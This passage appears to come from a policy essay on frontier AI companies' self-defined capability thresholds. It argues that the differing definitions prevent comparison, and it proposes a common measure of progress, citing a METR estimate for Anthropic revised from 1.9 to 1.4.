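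Because each company writes its own definition, no one can compare the companies. If OpenAI announced that it had reached "High" and Anthropic that it had met its threshold, a minister could not tell which was accelerating faster. A company can also change its definition as it approaches the threshold. Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, which makes this easier to spot, but it still decides the new wording.

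This is also a practical problem for Anthropic. To know whether its most demanding promise requires it to delay development, it has to judge whether a competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, and competitors do not report their progress using that definition. Each company may keep going because it cannot rule out that another is close behind.

Companies could keep their own thresholds but report their progress on a common measure. This would require less agreement than a shared threshold and would let outsiders see which companies were speeding up. The measure would still not be easy to interpret. When METR included every developer's models in its analysis, its estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
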